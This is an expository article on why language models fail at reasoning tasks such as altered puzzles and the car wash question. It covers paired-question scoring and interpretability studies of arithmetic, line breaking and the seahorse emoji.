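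A model that has memorised the old answer will fail when the numbers change, but one that has learned the method won't. An irrelevant clause can cause errors even in a model that has learned the method, if it tends to use every fact in the question. For example, if a question about the number of apples in a basket mentions that five of them are small, such a model might subtract five.

### Retrieved solutions and other explanations

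The most common explanation for the altered-puzzle failures is that a model recognises the question and reproduces the solution it has learned. Another possible explanation is that the model takes the change for a typing error and answers the question the sender probably meant, as a person might if they received the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple chameleons. That would be a fairly good reason for giving the "wrong" answer, because people often send models misspelt or garbled requests, and overlooking the mistake is usually the most helpful response.

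Rewording the puzzles doesn't tell us which explanation is right, because both predict better scores on the reworded questions. There is no famous puzzle about football fans, so a model has no solution to retrieve and no mistake to correct.

On the easy chameleon question, o1 calculated P + 2Y, where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and took the remainder after dividing by three. This remainder never changes when chameleons meet, so it is the kind of quantity needed for the original proof. With 15 of each colour, o1 correctly got 15 + 30 = 45 and a remainder of 0. If it had treated the 15 purple chameleons as a misprint for 13, it would have got 13 + 30 = 43 and a remainder of 1. Evidently, it read the new number but still used the old method. It correctly answered "yes" but didn't describe how the chameleons could do it.

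That is only one solution, and many others fit both explanations because the models gave the original answer without mentioning any difference. But some changes are hard to mistake for typing errors. Someone might type 15 for 13, but is unlikely to write by accident that a farmer's boat has room for a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage. New numbers of brothers and sisters in a question don't look like errors either.

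A researcher could test whether a model mistakes the change for a typing error by telling it that the wording is deliberate. If the model had been correcting a supposed error, it should then answer the question as written, but if it had retrieved a solution to the familiar question, it might well repeat that solution. A better score would not prove the typing-error explanation, because the warning could also make the model read more carefully.

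A model can also get the right answer by recalling it from its training data. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, got it right almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. On a similar but unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob, its accuracy collapsed. The researchers suspect that the published problem was in the model's training data.

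It is hard to be sure of this because the problem had been public for only a few weeks, but Nezhurina and colleagues showed that such a leak could produce the pattern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored close to zero, on examples of the published problem. It then scored close to 100% on most versions of that problem but still did badly on the one with Alice and Bob.

### The car wash question

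In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The post spread widely, probably because the mistake is so easy to see.

This question had no famous original, so the models had no published solution to reproduce and no standard wording to correct it to. If they were following a familiar pattern, it was a much more general one, the usual advice to walk short distances.

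Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the question ten times for a company that sells access to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Five models recommended driving every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. The wrong answers nearly always mentioned the short distance, the fuel or the environment. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, for example, sometimes chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

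Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. The question may therefore be less clear than it seems, or people may have clicked without thinking. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes two of the company's scientists on possible explanations. Marina Danilevsky emphasizes intent, which a model has to guess from very few words. Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off.

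Wunderlich's results partly support Hay. Grok 4.1 was right in eight runs out of ten with reasoning and in none without it. But a reasoning version of Kimi K2 was right in only two, so a chain of thought does not reliably prevent the error.

The question doesn't say where the car is, which may contribute to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, as though the car were already there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt stating that the car was parked in the driveway at home. The model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, up from none without that detail. The missing location doesn't explain the 14 answers that were still wrong.

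Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have the relevant knowledge. When it answered wrongly and Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model nearly always corrected itself. Jo acknowledges that this question is a strong hint, so the corrections don't show that the model would have found the problem unaided.

### What distance does to the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the answer depends on the distance. They used seven models with publicly available weights, which allowed them to calculate exact probabilities: five of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They gave each model the question, started its reply with the word "Final:", and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

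s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Here p(walk) and p(drive) are the probabilities the model gives to the two words. The score s is positive when "walk" is more likely and negative when "drive" is more likely. At s = 2.4, "walk" is about 11 times as likely as "drive".

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop as a control. For coffee, s should be positive at short distances and fall below zero at long ones. For the car wash, distance shouldn't affect the choice, since the car has to be there even if the car wash is next door. A model that followed this constraint would produce a flat curve below zero.

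A model might instead treat the need for the car as one more consideration to set against the distance. Its car wash curve would then have the same shape as its coffee curve, but lie lower:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

In this formula, d is the distance and δ is how much the errand shifts the score. A negative δ moves the model towards driving.

All seven models produced the sloping, shifted curve. The correlation r between a model's two curves, which would be 1 if they rose and fell in exact proportion, ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The table gives five of the models' scores at 10 metres, their average shifts over all distances, and the shortest tested distance at which each preferred driving to the car wash.

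| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Average shift δ | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings of the question. The errand did affect their scores. It shifted Qwen3-4B's score more than any other model's, but that model preferred walking short distances so strongly that it still gave the wrong answer.

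GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred driving in all six wordings, but this does not show that it understood the constraint. The errand shifted its score by about as much as it shifted the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B had only a slight preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer.

A sloping curve alone doesn't prove that a model ignored the constraint, because a model that followed it could still become more certain about driving as the distance grew. GPT-OSS-120B could be such a model, since its car wash curve never rises above zero, but its results in other tests make this unlikely. In Wunderlich's test, it recommended driving in only one run out of ten. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a wider set of questions in which something has to be present at the destination, and GPT-OSS-120B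 had the second-lowest score, answering correctly 32% of the time.

The formula is also only approximate. A high r shows that two curves have a similar shape, but not that they are equally steep or a constant distance apart. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres and averaged 4.9. Li and colleagues read the probabilities before the model wrote anything, so the curves describe its immediate preference, which a chain of thought might change.

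The curves also matched for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop, with r at least 0.80. The tyre shop is a doubtful example, because someone with a flat tyre has a good reason not to drive. Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. These curves also had similar shapes, with r from 0.51 to 0.94, but the shift was usually so large that most models chose correctly at every value. A model that only weighs a constraint against other considerations can therefore be right most of the time, but will tend to fail where the opposing consideration is strongest.

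### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may do so because the car has to be there, or just because it tends to recommend driving. We can tell which by changing the errand. If the person only wants to buy a gift card there, walking is the better choice, and a model that still recommends driving probably did not base its original answer on the need to bring the car.

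Li and colleagues first tried this with 500 prompts about everyday decisions, but the two versions of a question differed in length by ten words on average, so a different answer could have come from any of the other changes. They then built a second set, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of questions that differ only in one fact that changes the right answer. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. A pair could go into the set only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version.

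Li and colleagues call the version in which the hidden constraint applies Active, and the version in which it doesn't apply Removed. The constrained action is the one that the constraint calls for, such as driving to the car wash. For each model they estimated two probabilities:

- p_A is the probability that the model chooses the constrained action in the Active version, where it is correct.
- p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where it is wrong.

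Selectivity, S, is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chose correctly would have p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always chose the constrained action would also have p_A = 1, but its p_R would be 1 too, so S = 0.

A test that contains only Active questions measures p_A alone. To compare that with performance on both versions, Li and colleagues use the average of the model's accuracy on the two, which they call selective balanced accuracy:

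SBA = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R))

The model can make two kinds of error. Over-activation, OA = p_R, is acting on a constraint that isn't there, and under-activation, UA = 1 − p_A, is missing one that is. Subtracting SBA from p_A gives

p_A − SBA = ½(OA − UA)

so a test with only Active questions makes a model look better than it is whenever the model invents constraints more often than it misses them.

Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.000 and p_R = 0.184, so its selectivity was 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816. It never missed a constraint (UA = 0), so the Active questions overstated its accuracy by ½(0.184 − 0) = 0.092. GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.916 and p_R = 0.306, so its selectivity was 0.610. Its UA was 0.084, so the Active questions overstated its accuracy by ½(0.306 − 0.084) = 0.111.

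| | p_A | p_R | S | SBA | p_A − SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.032 |

All ten models in this test over-activated more than they under-activated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the Active questions but came fourth in selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and only slightly. The raters' figure of 0.867 is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions and dropped those the raters disagreed on.

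Some models still made the original car wash error. When an object had to be present at the destination, the models chose the constrained action in 73% of Active answers, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 got 47% of these questions right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. Over-activation varied much less between kinds of constraint.

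Some models failed to infer a constraint but could use it once it was stated. Li and colleagues added either a clause stating the missing fact, such as the couch's weight, or an irrelevant clause about its fabric. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one did. It made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which already got every Active question right.

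Grading can also go wrong when a test uses pairs of questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers using notes that described the constraint in the Active version. It marked 95 out of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. It made no such mistakes when the notes contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

### Prompts that seem to help

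If a model misses a constraint because it answers too quickly, instructions to think first might help. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps and resources. They preregistered the 12 resulting comparisons, meaning they wrote down their planned analysis before collecting the data.

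Only one of the 12 tests showed a reliable improvement. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, and DeepSeek-R1 was already among the most selective models. Half of the estimates were negative. Li and colleagues used a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, which would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time if no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent.

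GPT-5.4's results show that a prompt can look harmless or even useful without paired scoring. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy on Active questions, but raised over-activation by 0.049. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, the same instruction raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. The two sets differ in wording, format and grading, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

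A fourth prompt, which Li and colleagues kept out of the main comparison, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Active questions hardly changed, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it began to apply constraints that weren't there.

Jo's experiments found much larger effects on the single car wash question. Jo had the model use a template called STAR, in which it sets out the situation, task, action and result before giving its recommendation. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. The model had described the task in terms of the car (for example, getting the car to the car wash) in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

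The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the template on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo placed the template inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

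Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, reached the point that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test the instructions separately.

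Neither of Jo's studies included a question where walking was the right answer, so the template may have made the model more attentive to the constraint or just more inclined to recommend driving. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score came from the template and how much from the newer model.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, are also more optimistic about prompts. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that suggest a calculation. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers. They often had the relevant knowledge when the researchers asked about it separately, and adding short instructions prevented many of the failures.

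This result and Li and colleagues' seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. Every request in Wu and colleagues' benchmark has a flaw, so a higher score on it doesn't show whether the same instructions also make a model find fault with sensible requests. Li and colleagues' Removed questions test for that error.

### Later models

The original question has become a poor test because it is now famous. Danilevsky says models have already learned such viral questions. Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, later gave a reworded version to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All six chose to take the car, and one cited the published test to support its answer. But *The Carwash Test, Part II*, an informal retest by chorrocks from May 2026, reported that most models still failed.

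More careful measurements from July 2026 show that the underlying problem had outlasted the famous example. Li and colleagues found that several models still missed constraints like the car wash one in new questions, and that even the models that caught every such constraint also applied constraints that weren't there. In Wu and colleagues' test, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 55% of the traps. That figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had made a strong model fail.

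Developers have released stronger models since July, which may well do better. A correct answer to the original question would be weak evidence of improvement, for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on the published Alice problem was. A better test would be to ask a new model about both washing a car and buying a gift card at the car wash. A model that had merely memorised the answer to the viral question might recommend driving for the gift card as well, just as earlier models gave the old solution to the easy chameleon puzzle.

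Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. The shifted curves describe how a model's preference depends on the distance and the errand, but they don't show that the model represents these separately and adds them up. Li and colleagues suggest looking for the process that produces the curves by comparing the model's internal numbers on minimal pairs. The two questions in a pair differ in only one fact, so any difference in the numbers must come from that fact.

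## Can the suspected strategy be found inside the model?

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can record everything the model computes while it answers a question, but the record is hard to search because it is so large. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, has 124 million weights, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token at each of 12 layers. Researchers therefore look for something specific, such as a letter count or a half-finished answer, and then test whether the model uses it.

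Some researchers start from a known failure and look for its cause. Others work out how a model does something well and use that to predict a failure nobody has seen yet. Prediction is harder, but a correct prediction is stronger evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the explanation to fit the result.

### Tools for looking inside

Each layer of a model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information mainly from those that get the largest shares. Researchers can read off these shares, which they call the attention pattern. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is.

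A linear probe tests whether some fact can be read from the residual stream. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of how many characters it has written on the current line. The researcher records the residual stream at many tokens where the count is known, and fits a formula:

count ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is a number from the residual stream, and the fitting procedure chooses each w and b. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fitted such a probe to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. This shows that the count can be read from the residual stream, but not that the model uses it. The probe also misleadingly suggested that the count is represented along a straight line, when it actually follows a curve that twists through six dimensions.

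The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. At the end of its computation, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The lens applies this final step early:

P⁽ˡ⁾(X) = softmax(W · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))_X

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream after layer l, "norm" rescales it, the matrix W produces the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result estimates the probability that the model would output token X if it had to answer at layer l.

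*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the lens to a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. Until about layer 21, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero whether or not the model went on to use it. The probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model used it. In failures where the pull towards the word was strong, the final probability was 0.86, only slightly below the 0.94 without the instruction.

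The lens can also suggest where a wrong answer comes from. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a model that operates web pages and sometimes tries to use buttons or boxes that aren't there. In those cases, the late layers settled on generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", whereas they settled on the page's own labels when the model chose something that did exist. Before a wrong "Search", the lens often showed the Chinese word for it, which suggests that the model was using a general idea of what web pages contain rather than the page itself.

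nostalgebraist, who introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT* (2020), warned that it shows only part of what the model is doing. Lenses can also seem better than they are. Anthropic's newer J-lens estimates which words become more likely, immediately or later, if someone slightly changes a layer's activity. *J-Lens, a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that one version of this lens seemed to come out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses across all the prompts consisted of nine filler tokens. Guessing commas and spaces can earn a good score because they are common in any text.

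Researchers can only read a model's internal activity with probes and lenses. To find out whether a part of the model affects its behaviour, they have to change that part. In ablation, they set the part's output to zero, or to its average, and check whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace the output with what the same part produced for a different question.

### One subtraction, neuron by neuron

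Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, gets many short arithmetic problems right and some wrong. The errors suggest that it doesn't reliably carry out the method children learn at school, but it solves far too many problems to have memorised all the answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) looks for the procedure it does use. The paper's running example is "226 − 68 =". Llama receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the digits separately.

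They first identified the parts of the model involved in the calculation. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the output of one part at a time with its output for 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, changed. Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copied the numbers and the operator to the final token. MLPs wrote the answer there from layer 16 onwards, and a linear probe could read it accurately only after that point.

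Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots had a recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example to its size, and later neurons often use their output.

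No single neuron needs to identify 158. The table shows an invented example with three heuristics and four candidate answers, but the real model has many more of both. Each entry is the amount a heuristic adds to a candidate's logit.

| Heuristic | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
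| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Only 158 fits all three heuristics, so it has the highest total. Softmax gives it a probability of 67% and 168 a probability of 15%. If the third heuristic failed to respond to this sum, 158 and 168 would tie at 4, and the model would be equally likely to give the correct answer or one that is exactly ten too large.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types by rule, then tested whether each type worked as described. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums to which its heuristic applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other sums. Some accuracy remained, partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. For a particular sum, removing neurons whose heuristics applied to it reduced accuracy much more than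 removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't.

They considered two explanations for the wrong sums. Perhaps too few heuristics apply to some sums, or enough apply but give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 sums that Llama got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker, which fits the second.

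A slight average difference over 100 sums is a modest result. An observer couldn't use it to predict which sums Llama will get wrong or what wrong answers it will give, both of which Brown and VanLehn's bugs predicted for pupils. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by eye, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. They add that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

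Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a simpler division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. If the model always adds this way, a fault in the first path should give an answer with the correct last digit that is off by ten or so, and a fault in the second should give an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit.

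When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description matches the explanations of addition in its training text, but not the computation the researchers had traced. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence about the strategy it used, even when the answer is right and the method it describes would work.

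### The missing seahorse

In 2025, many people found that asking ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, produced long and confused replies. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, a report from the German technology news site heise, describes GPT-5 stringing together horses, unicorns and sea creatures while repeatedly correcting itself. Claude did little better, but Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

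*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, used the logit lens and found that the late layers build up something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". A similar combination works for emojis that exist. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that a model about to write "hello" has to make its residual stream resemble the numbers that stand for the token "hello". For a seahorse emoji there is nothing to match, so the final step selects whatever is closest, such as a tropical fish or a horse.

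This also explains the loops. Once the model outputs the fish, the fish becomes part of its input, and the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse. It then builds much the same combination again and outputs another wrong animal.

Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails. That cannot be the whole explanation.

The failure starts with the model's error that a seahorse emoji exists. A model that had the facts right could write that there is no such emoji, using tokens it already has. In a passage that *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Vogel suggests that models make this error because many people believe in the emoji, or because so many other sea animals have one. The lack of a token for the emoji explains the odd form the failure takes.

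The logit lens requires a model's weights, so outsiders can use it on Llama but not on GPT-5 or Claude, where the explanation rests on similar behaviour. The lens also shows a model's internal states without changing them, so it can't establish that they cause the replies. A stronger test would remove the "seahorse" part of the combination in an open model and check whether the replies still drift towards horses and fish.

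Like the car wash question, the seahorse emoji question is now too famous for newer models' answers to be very informative. In Opper's one-off poll *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.4 and four other models all answered that there wasn't one. But in another Opper poll, Kimi K2.5 answered that the emoji had been part of Unicode, the international standard for characters, since version 13.0.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks

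Emails, program code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that continues such a text has to break the lines in the right places. The model can't see when a line is nearly full, because it receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters, by the third line.

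In their main example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. The researchers traced the computation in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters so far. They use the last line break as a starting point, multiply the number of tokens since then by the average token length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Ten tokens would give a first estimate of about 40. Heads in the next layer refine it.
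2. Other heads measure the width of earlier lines by counting the characters between line breaks.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two counts. Each attends strongly to the previous line break when the current count is a certain distance below the width. The model needs several of them, because the output of one head is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17.
4. Later layers combine the space left with the length of the coming word, and make a line break more likely if the word won't fit.

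To check that the model uses its count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold it. This did substantial harm only where the next token was a line break, and they compared it with removing six random dimensions. They also changed the count without changing the text:

new activity = old activity − μ₄₂ + μ_c

μ₄₂ is the model's average activity at tokens 42 characters into a line, and μ_c is the average at another position c. Substituting a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. This is much better evidence than the probe because it shows that the prediction depends on the count.

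The study is also a reason to be careful with the arithmetic result. Gurnee and colleagues first found ten features, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, which looks rather like a bag of heuristics. They later realised that the features approximately described one smooth curve, and that the model compares counts by rotating it. The range neurons in Llama may likewise be pieces of something simpler. Other researchers have found models that arrange numbers in a helix and use it to add, although Nikankin and colleagues think the repeating patterns behind such accounts are only part of the mechanism.

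### An illusion made from two characters

Gurnee and colleagues knew that the count starts from the last line break, so they looked for something that would interfere with it. They searched other kinds of text for places where the same heads attended to something else, and found the string @@. In git diffs, which list changes to a file, @@ marks off a header at the start of a line, and it can make sense to count from the @@ instead of from the line break.

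They then put @@ into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line the same length. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one now also attended to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

Any odd characters might have had this effect, so the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Without an insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most of the strings changed this only moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely token. A few lowered the probability sharply, including >>, }}, || and @@, and most of these occur in code or separate one piece of text from another. The strings that drew the heads' attention away also tended to lower the probability most.

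The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. If the part after the @@ was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, regardless of the order of the options. This fits the explanation, because a model that counts from the @@ should ignore what comes before it.

The correlation comes from variations on a single example, and it has another possible explanation. Strings that look like code might both draw the attention of these heads and shift the model's predictions toward a different kind of text, in which line breaks fall elsewhere. One way to test this is to leave the @@ in place and force the heads to attend to the line break again. If the change in attention causes the error, the correct prediction should return.

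Gurnee and colleagues suggest a loose parallel with human visual illusions, in which a cue that is informative in one setting distorts a judgement in another. They don't claim a direct analogy.

Other models also break lines. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that identified line breaking as a distinct skill in a model with only 70 million weights. They also published diagrams of the computation for one line-break example in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Other researchers can build on these diagrams, but one per model doesn't establish that either model counts the way Claude does, or that @@ would mislead it.

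Gurnee and colleagues think the line-breaking mechanism was so clear partly because the task is very common in training and models do it well. If they are right, failures on unusual tasks may be harder to trace. Their first attempts with probes and patching went badly because they looked for quantities the model didn't represent separately.

### The feature that fired on "keys"

A small study of GPT-2 shows how easily a search for causes can go wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model got 79.7% of them right.

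The successes and failures were compared using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its dictionary had 24,576 features, labeled by other language models. Feature 17,491 stood out, with an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its label referred to cryptographic keys.

In 45 of the sentences, the object being given was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature barely activated unless the sentence contained "the keys". An obvious explanation is that GPT-2 mistook house keys for encryption keys, and that this confusion disrupted its choice of name.

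If so, removing the feature should raise accuracy. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it from the residual stream, accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Removal therefore didn't restore accuracy, though a drop from three correct answers to two is too small to show that it did harm.

The feature was also less special than it had seemed. A simple formula fitted to all 768 numbers in the residual stream predicted failure about as well as one fitted to the best 100 features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.929 and 0.927, while feature 17,491 alone scored 0.839. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with newly generated sentences, for five runs in all. GPT-2 failed on between 75% and 93.3% of the "keys" sentences in every run, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one.

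The trouble with "keys" is therefore real, but its cause is unknown. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the feature may be a by-product of the word, that several features may act together, or that the damage may happen in an earlier layer.

The failures may also have a more ordinary explanation. "John gave the keys to" can continue with "the car" or "the house", which is much less natural after "John gave a drink to". The researchers counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the expected name, so a sensible answer like "the car" would count as a failure. Before looking for a cause inside the model, it would be sensible to read what GPT-2 wrote in those 42 cases and check whether this happened.

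### Controls for a mechanistic explanation

Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that any study of this kind remove the suspected cause, compare it with a simpler predictor, and repeat the search on new data. The arithmetic and line-break studies suggest other checks.

Removing part of a model to test its role needs a comparison, because damaging almost any part can make the model worse. That is why Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons whose heuristics didn't apply, and Gurnee and colleagues removed random dimensions. A removal that turned errors into correct answers would be much more convincing than one that turned correct answers into errors, because accidental damage easily causes errors but rarely corrects them.

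A failed removal is harder to interpret. In Llama, switching off one type of heuristic left most of the accuracy intact because other heuristics promoted the same answer. If the trouble with "keys" is similarly spread over several features, removing one would change little even if it contributed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's result rules out feature 17,491 as the sole cause at that layer, but the feature could still be one of several causes.

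An explanation should also distinguish information the model lacks from information it has but doesn't use. *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* describes a model that answers questions about pictures. The model often ignored the evidence in a picture when asked a yes-or-no question, but answered almost perfectly when given a choice, such as "is this a lamp or a dog?" The Jacobian lens detected the relevant knowledge inside the model, which suggests that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

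The car wash question would suit these methods well. If a model weighs the distance and the errand separately, as Li and colleagues' curves suggest, replacing its internal representation of 50 metres with that of 5 kilometres should move its preference towards driving by about the same amount whether the errand is a car wash or a coffee. Replacing the representation of the errand should shift the preference by a similar amount at every distance. Patching in activations from a reworded question with the same distance and errand should change very little. If the effect of replacing the distance depended strongly on the errand, or the reverse, the simple weighing account would be wrong, even if it fit the model's answers well.

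## Do models make the same mistakes as people, and what would that show?

Psychologists have spent more than a century cataloguing people's mistakes, so one way to study a model is to check whether it makes the same ones. The usual reasoning, which Ullman gives, is that if a system could have learned many different procedures but is subject to the same illusions as people, it may have learned a procedure like theirs. By the same reasoning, an error that people don't make, such as the one that @@ causes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests a different procedure.

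A shared error is good evidence for a shared strategy only if a model with a different strategy would be unlikely to make it. Language models are trained on many descriptions of human errors, so they can often give the answer a person would without reaching it the way a person does. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions about illusions without the pictures, and it still got 88% of the questions about motion illusions right.

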